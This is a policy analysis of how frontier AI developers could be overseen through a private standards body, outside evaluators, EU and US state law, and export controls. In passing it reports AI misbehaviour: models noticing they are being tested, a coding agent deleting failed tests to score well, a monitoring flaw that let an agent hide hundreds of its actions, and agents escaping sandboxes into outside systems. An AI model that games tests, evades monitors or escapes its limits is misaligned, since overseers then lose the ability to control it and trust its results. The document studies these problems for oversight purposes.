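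Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, recommends something similar for AI, with an independent board to write standards and auditors to check that companies follow them. He worries that any new federal regulator would answer to the president, since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he can dismiss the heads of almost all independent agencies. This is a serious objection to giving SAFA a federal backstop, because a president could use it to punish companies he disliked. But the accounting board became independent because it wanted something from a public authority. SAFA's founders would need a similar reason to give up control, and state governments, foreign regulators or large customers might have to provide it.

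### What frontier AI has in common with these industries

Frontier AI has only a few leading American developers, which should make self-regulation easier. Companies in a small group can more easily notice when one of them isn't doing its share. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care. The comparison with INPO is weaker for companies outside the group, because INPO includes every American nuclear operator, while SAFA might start without Meta.

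The developers also share a reputation to some extent. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations adopt industry codes when the public sees their industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers faced similar distrust in September 2026. Gadinis lists proposals from that month that would have affected the whole industry, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause until a new federal agency was in place. Such proposals give a careful developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But King and Lenox, writing about the chemical industry, warn that companies can also protect a shared reputation with better publicity. INPO's members had a more direct reason to prevent accidents, because another meltdown could have led the government to close all their plants.

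Frontier AI has no gatekeeper comparable to the card networks and no federal regulator comparable to the NRC, so a developer can release a frontier model without SAFA's approval or a federal license.

The dangers of frontier AI are also less familiar. INPO's inspectors already know many of the ways a reactor can fail, and card assessors can recognize an unencrypted database. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A standard that listed only known failures would miss new ones. If SAFA certified general procedures instead, it could repeat Responsible Care's experience with certification.

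SAFA would also need a way to find out whether its standards worked. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made both members and non-members report their emissions. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Since January 2026, according to Gadinis, California has required the largest frontier developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, but those reports don't cover the near misses and failed safeguards that would show a problem early. Researchers could repeat King and Lenox's comparison for AI only if SAFA's members and some companies outside it published comparable figures.

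## Who would test the models, and what could they not find out?

A few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, would probably do most of the outside testing under a private regime. They can find serious problems when a developer gives them good access, but they can't force a developer to give it. They also can't judge some weapons risks properly, because the necessary knowledge is classified. They have much less money than the developers, but that would be easier to fix than the lack of guaranteed access or classified knowledge.

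### What an outside check requires

An evaluator needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Suppose the public version completes 5 out of 100 cyberattacks in a test. The evaluator can't tell whether the model is bad at hacking or its safeguards blocked the other 95. If a version without safeguards completes 60, the model is dangerous, and the risk from the public version depends largely on how hard its safeguards are to get around.

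METR (2026) had both versions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It also had the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can show that the model is cheating or reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the software that lets the model work as an agent. A capable model can look weak if the evaluator sets up this software badly.

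Testers should also have a version close to the one the developer will release. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates.

Even good tests of a finished model can mislead. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings tested. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

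Training records can help evaluators because they show what the developer rewarded. If a coding agent earned high scores by deleting the tests its code had failed, an evaluator has a reason to look for similar cheating elsewhere. The evaluator also needs to know how the developer uses its own models. Developers often give their newest models to staff before releasing them to the public, so a check at public release can come too late to prevent harm inside the company.

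METR tried a broader kind of check in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished evidence about whether agents could cause harm inside the companies. METR looked at what the agents could do, why they might cause harm, and whether the company would give them the opportunity. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that people would learn much more about misalignment from repeating such company-wide assessments than from testing one model at its release.

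Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who know which records are worth reading. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR.

Testing takes time. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's output often included statements that it thought it was being tested, and Apollo would have needed much longer to design experiments that could reveal much about its alignment. Apollo's refusal was more informative than a hurried assessment would have been, but Apollo had no power to delay the release, and Anthropic went ahead without its assessment.

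The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was also short of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had two days at OpenAI, then returned twice, for six days in total. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. More staff and time would have helped, but Greenblatt also said researchers lack good methods for understanding many agents working together.

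Finally, evaluators must be able to publish what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public post about the evaluation. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed anything.

### Who the evaluators are

METR is probably the best-known evaluator, and it has grown quickly. It had 20 employees in early 2024 (TIME, *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026 (CNBC, 2026).

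METR's income has grown faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million in the previous six months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) described an earlier award of about $17 million, more than all the contributions METR reported for that year.

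The other evaluators have narrower specialities. Transluce studies how models behave and how well developers test them. Goodfire, a company, examines the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. Vals AI, which measures how well models do professional work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, according to CNBC. The consulting firm Accenture is much bigger than any of these, but its specialist AI business, Faculty, does the evaluation work.

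These organisations are small next to the developers they check. METR's $71 million is about one two-thousandth of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand. SAFA could close much of the funding gap cheaply. If its three founders each paid $50 million a year into a common fund, the total would be more than twice METR's recent commitments. But training people who can investigate a frontier developer would take longer, and the developers compete to hire them.

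### Who pays, and what they might want

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the question an auditor would face after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR tries to avoid the problem by taking no money from AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept extensive free use of the companies' models and access that only they can provide. A developer could hurt METR by withdrawing either, although this would look bad if METR had just criticised that developer.

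Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators that have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a better arrangement, but says that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

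A common pool would work best if the developers also gave up the right to choose their evaluators. Otherwise an evaluator could still lose work by being strict. SAFA could collect the money and assign evaluators, but its founders would still control SAFA. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants a government to license evaluators because he fears that they would otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

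### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can follow up a suspicious result by reading the code or asking the person who wrote it.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the system that monitors the company's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and someone accompanied them on site.

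In three weeks, two evaluators embedded at OpenAI found a flaw that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. They also found a way that the company's coding agents might escape security limits and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The exercise is good evidence for embedding evaluators, since a test of the finished model would probably have missed what they found.

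OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments since Altman's promise on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
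- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

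OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some limits. Evaluators often work with several developers, and a researcher who learned how OpenAI trains its models could carry that knowledge to a competitor. Company devices and waiting periods between jobs can reduce this risk. Protecting trade secrets seems a weaker reason for requiring that OpenAI be told when an employee wants to raise a safety concern.

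The rules on publication vary a good deal, even among assessments of the same company:

| Assessment | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the whole post |
| METR's assessment of four companies, 2026 | Each company decided which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
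| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, announced November 2026 | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

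Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are an improvement, because readers can at least learn that something is missing. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

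Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check is close to the external auditor's job under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI nevertheless said the assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI could therefore meet the accord's 31 December deadline without hiring anyone to do that job.

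Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest, although Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

Faculty is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that would use their own money. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reports that this led some people to call for new regulation.

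By early December, both companies had chosen evaluators, but OpenAI had not given its four evaluators the access that Altman promised. If Apollo's four months started with the announcement, they would end around March 2027, so Apollo's findings may come too late to influence the design of SAFA, which the founders hoped to launch by early 2027.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information".

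Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. In his last week, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

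OpenAI disputed their account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It signed those contracts the next month.

Both accounts could be partly true. The employees may have broken a confidentiality rule while trying to give evaluators something they needed, and nobody has published enough about what they shared to show whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators themselves. A standard could reduce this fear by listing what employees may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and by forbidding companies to punish them for it.

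### What governments know that private testers don't

OpenAI says the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other countries.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, because the same document asks Congress to replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal law. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) similarly cites the need for classified systems as a reason for states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. But the point about secrets is hard to dispute.

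To test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a private evaluator can hire chemists and compare the model's answers with published research. A model that only repeats that research may give little extra help. The dangerous information could be how to fix a step at which real weapons programmes have failed. Government specialists may know which steps those are, but a private evaluator generally won't. It could therefore pass a model that has supplied such a fix, or flag one that has only repeated published research.

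Testing models for knowledge of nuclear weapons raises a further legal problem. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of these weapons is secret even if a private person works it out without seeing any government document. An evaluator who got a model to produce a working design might not be allowed to keep it, let alone publish it.

In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to build a filter for suspicious conversations about nuclear technology. Government specialists tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of warning signs that it was allowed to see, so it could build the filter without learning the underlying secrets. This is only a partial solution, because an auditor without a security clearance would have to trust that the government's list was a good one.

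Secure facilities depend partly on money. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. The testers had sometimes deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. A well-funded private laboratory could build a properly isolated network for such tests, but it couldn't load classified information onto that network without the government's approval.

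### What CAISI can do

CAISI is the obvious link between this secret knowledge and the developers, although a developer can decline to work with it. In 2024, OpenAI promised CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, early access to its next major model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI later gave the institute early versions of o3 to test for cyber and biological capabilities.

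METR's commitments over six months were about seven times CAISI's $10 million annual budget. CAISI can draw on experts elsewhere in the government, but only if their agencies cooperate.

OpenAI's June proposals give some idea of what CAISI needs. They would make it a permanent body with its own legal powers, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, and give it classified computing. National security agencies would have to supply it with staff and data. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would need its evaluation before release.

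Even then, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, although it would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule would protect companies from delays at CAISI, but it would also let a government make the mandatory test meaningless by underfunding CAISI.

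Secrecy also limits what CAISI can offer a private regime. CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so SAFA's auditors might know that it had tested a model but not what it found. A short public result, such as whether the model crossed an agreed threshold, would help them without revealing the classified part of the test.

### What a private body could buy or negotiate

SAFA could get most of what an ordinary safety evaluation needs through money and contracts with its members.

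| Need | What a private body could arrange | What only a state can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Models, training records and internal code | Access as a condition of membership | Access to a company that refuses |
| Interviews with staff | A contractual ban on punishing employees who talk to evaluators | Protection that applies whether or not the company agrees |
| Independent funding | A common pool, with evaluators assigned by someone other than the developer | Tax money that doesn't depend on members |
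| Weapons expertise | Chemists, biologists and former government scientists | Permission to use classified knowledge |
| Secure testing | An isolated laboratory | Approval to hold classified information |
| Dangerous materials | Experiments at a licensed laboratory | The licence |

The first two rows would require SAFA's founders to give up almost nothing except secrecy, but OpenAI's November terms suggest that they will be reluctant to do that. If they did, SAFA could probably learn more about deception, faulty monitoring and escaped agents than any government now knows. Judging these risks requires mostly information that the companies hold, whereas judging weapons risks also requires the government's secrets.

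Private organizations could do the classified testing. Contractors already operate national laboratories such as Los Alamos, and their staff hold security clearances. A federal agency could sponsor clearances for a few of SAFA's evaluators without helping to write SAFA's standards. The agency could also withdraw those clearances, so SAFA's classified testing would last only as long as the agency supported it.

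## What can a statutory regulator compel?

A statutory regulator can demand a developer's private documents, test its models, order it to fix or withdraw them, and fine it. The European Commission has had all these powers over frontier developers since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly used only the power to demand documents. American states can also bind developers without the federal government's help, although their fines are tiny compared with what a frontier model can earn.

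### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the threshold for the lower tier at 10²³ training operations. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy.

The upper tier starts at 10²⁵ operations, where the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. EUbusiness explains that the developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without delay". It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The AI Office can also place a smaller model in this tier if it considers the model dangerous enough.

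In May 2026 Epoch AI listed about 18 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, only three of which used more than 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's four duties are broad. A developer must reduce systemic risk, for example, but the law doesn't specify by how much or how to measure it. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, and following it is a straightforward way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

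Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare files. If a similar intrusion in Europe counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have five days to report it.

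The Code also requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

Other parts concern how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is done properly. The signatory must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so it cannot comply just by assigning the roles on paper.

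Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Meta can expect more requests for information than the signatories and will have to answer them in more detail. A company that refuses to join SAFA would face no comparable obligations.

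### The Commission's powers

If the Commission suspects that a developer can't properly monitor its agents, it can first demand the developer's documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the Commission or its experts access, including to source code if they ask for it, whereas private evaluators have no right to access.

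If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds: breaking the rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring an ordered remedy, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

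### What the maximum fine changes

The compliance inequality, p × S + B > G, assumes that a company always pays the sanction once someone has proved a breach. A regulator might decide not to punish it, so the inequality needs another term:

p × u × S + B > G

Here u is the chance that the regulator imposes the full fine once it has proved a breach.

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion. The table assumes a turnover of €300 billion, which gives a maximum fine of exactly €9 billion. The other numbers come from the invented example of a company deciding whether to delay a release by two months, with euros in place of dollars. The private benefit of complying (B) is €0.4 billion, and the gain from releasing early (G) is €1.5 billion.

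| Turnover | Maximum fine (S) | Detection (p) | Use of the power (u) | p × u × S + B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €300bn | €9bn | 60% | 100% | €5.8bn | Waits |
| €300bn | €9bn | 60% | 50% | €3.1bn | Waits |
| €300bn | €9bn | 60% | 10% | €0.9bn | Releases early |
| €300bn | €9bn | 20% | 50% | €1.3bn | Releases early |
| €20bn (invented) | €0.6bn | 100% | 100% | €1.0bn | Releases early |

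To make a company of Alphabet's size wait, the Commission needs just over a 20% chance of imposing the full fine if there is a 60% chance of detection, and about a 61% chance if there is a 20% chance of detection.

The fine deters smaller developers much less. In this example, a company with a turnover below about €37 billion would release early even if it were certain to pay the maximum. The fine is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it is smaller relative to current sales if a company is growing quickly, as a successful AI developer might be.

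An order to withdraw the model could work better. If the smaller developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, losing them would cost it €4 billion a year. With a 60% chance of detection and a 50% chance that the Commission would then order withdrawal, the expected loss would be €1.2 billion. Together with the €0.4 billion benefit of complying, that would be just enough to make the company wait.

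The Commission also tends to fine companies far less than the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, so the total was roughly 3% of the maximum. A fine of the same share of the AI Act's maximum would be about €270 million, too little to affect the decision in the example.

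### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others, and asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

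It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. The commentary calls them legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply and doesn't mention an exception for simple requests, so a developer that ignored one would risk a fine.

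The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into outside organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission received replies on 24 November.

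The Commission may next open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that it planned to do so in December or January, though a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but Bloomberg didn't mention any plan to investigate Google.

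An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes showed a failure to assess risk during internal research.

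If the courts side with the lawmakers, the Act would not cover the best-known frontier incidents of 2026. Under the official's reading it would, but only after an agent had escaped. The argument about risk assessment would be the most useful for prevention, because it would let the Commission examine a developer's precautions before anything went wrong.

The Commission also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office has about 125. It is building secure facilities to test models itself and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should improve its chances of detecting a breach. But it depends heavily on what developers report. An open letter from three European policy organisations asked the EU to build the capacity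 to check developers' claims about their computing use and test results.

The Commission might not use its strongest powers even if it had the staff. An EU official told the news agency AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use them fully against American companies because Europe depends on American technology (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). Developers that believe this will assume a low value for u, however large the maximum fine.

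It is too early to conclude that they are right. By early December the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and it has been slow to fine companies under similar laws. It opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act in 2023, but didn't fine X until December 2025.

### State laws in the United States

American states can regulate frontier developers without any federal agency taking part. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

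| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same thresholds | Publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |
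| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers and their outside auditors | Publish a safety framework; protect whistleblowers; have an independent audit every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Audits from 2028 |

The fines are small compared with what a company could gain from an early release. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A gain of $1.5 billion would cover New York's higher fine 500 times.

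These laws are probably more useful for the information they produce. A developer covered by SB 53 has to follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When frameworks were voluntary, developers often failed to identify such changes clearly. A developer can still weaken its framework, but the law makes that harder to do quietly.

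California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills, New York after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept it. Lehane describes the Illinois audits as independent verification of key disclosures, which is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe. California's SB 813 instead focuses on private bodies that verify AI systems. As introduced in 2025, it let developers choose whether to seek certification from a state-approved body, and certification would have helped them defend themselves in court.

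The state laws cover fewer harms than the EU's. They mainly concern catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means replacing or blocking them with federal law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order depends on judges siding with the task force or states giving in.

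In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft federal framework. But by the end of September Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation, so the state laws he disliked were not overridden.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They will probably want stronger federal rules in return for overriding the states. Trahan's involvement suggests that some Democrats would consider such a trade, but Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

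Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated OpenAI's June proposals for a federal law, warned that Congress can cancel state laws much faster than CAISI can develop tests to replace them. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, developers could spend years with neither state rules nor a working federal system. During that gap, SAFA might be the only body with detailed standards, but it would have no statutory authority.

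### The case against statutory regulation

Someone can distrust AI companies and still oppose a statutory regulator. Legislators have to write rules for a technology that changes within months and that nobody knows how to measure properly. If the rules are wrong, companies will spend money complying with them, and the public may think it is safer than it is.

Statutory rules are slow to write and change. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and Khan points out that four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and justify any change. This takes time, but it protects companies from arbitrary decisions and makes it harder for a few of them to rewrite the rules in private.

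The EU has partly avoided this problem by putting broad duties in the Act and the details in the Code. SAFA could move even faster, since its members could agree to replace a test within weeks. It would lose some of that speed if it consulted outsiders properly, and a disagreement among its founders could still block a change.

Acting quickly doesn't help a regulator much if nobody knows what to measure. Rules based on training compute can miss a small, efficient model that is more dangerous than a large one. Governor Gavin Newsom made this point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, warning that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". The AI Office's power to designate smaller models is a sensible response, but the office can use it only after it notices the danger.

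Loss of control is harder to regulate because there is no accepted way to measure it. A legislature can leave the rule vague, which makes it difficult to enforce, or require a particular test, which developers can then train their models to pass. A private body would have the same problem, because it would rely on the same immature science. Its only advantage would be that it could abandon a bad test sooner.

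Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. An official who can't tell whether a developer's explanation is correct may have to accept it. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, usually a developer. SAFA would find expertise more easily because it could pay industry salaries and borrow engineers from its members. But its founders would have even more influence over it than over a regulator.

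The shortage may be easier to fix than it looks. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new market of private auditors. Governments would need to pay a few hundred specialists well, but this would cost far less than a serious accident.

The last objection is political, and hiring more staff wouldn't resolve it. A regulator that can withdraw a dangerous model can also threaten a company whose views the government dislikes, or spare one that the government needs. The EU official's remark about American companies shows how a regulator in Europe could come to spare a company. In the United States, the president's new power to dismiss agency heads makes threats more likely.

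Politicians couldn't give SAFA direct orders, because no official would appoint or dismiss its leaders. Its members would still depend on the government for contracts and permission to export, so officials could pressure them individually. SAFA's founders could also use its rules against competitors. A developer can challenge a Commission fine before the Court of Justice, but SAFA's founders haven't explained how anyone could appeal against its decisions.

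## How much leverage do export controls and government purchasing give?

Export controls are the fastest way for the federal government to stop a frontier developer from offering a model. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours. Government purchasing is a weaker tool because federal contracts bring in a tiny share of developers' revenue. However, a purchasing ban can extend to the government's contractors. Neither power is tied to a safety standard. In 2026, officials used export controls against Anthropic because they thought its safeguards were too weak, and purchasing rules because they thought its restrictions were too strict.

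### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls what American companies may send abroad. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Suppose a supplier wants to send 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia. It would work through four steps:

1. Identify the item. BIS gives each kind of controlled good, software or technology a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090.
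2. Find out whether the shipment needs a licence. This depends mainly on the item and the destination, and since November 2026 most shipments of these chips to Malaysia have needed one. BIS may begin with a presumption that it will approve or refuse an application, or it may judge each case separately.
3. Check the end user and the end use. A company with headquarters in China needs a licence for these chips wherever its data centre is, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.
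4. Check whether American law covers foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can cover a chip made in Taiwan if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. The supplier therefore can't avoid the controls just by buying its chips abroad.

BIS has two other tools that matter for AI models. It can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking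 equipment to China.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Advanced chips provide one because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers, and a buyer can't copy them.

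Model weights are computer files, so a thief can send copies anywhere. Legally, however, closed weights are a fairly easy case for export controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself.

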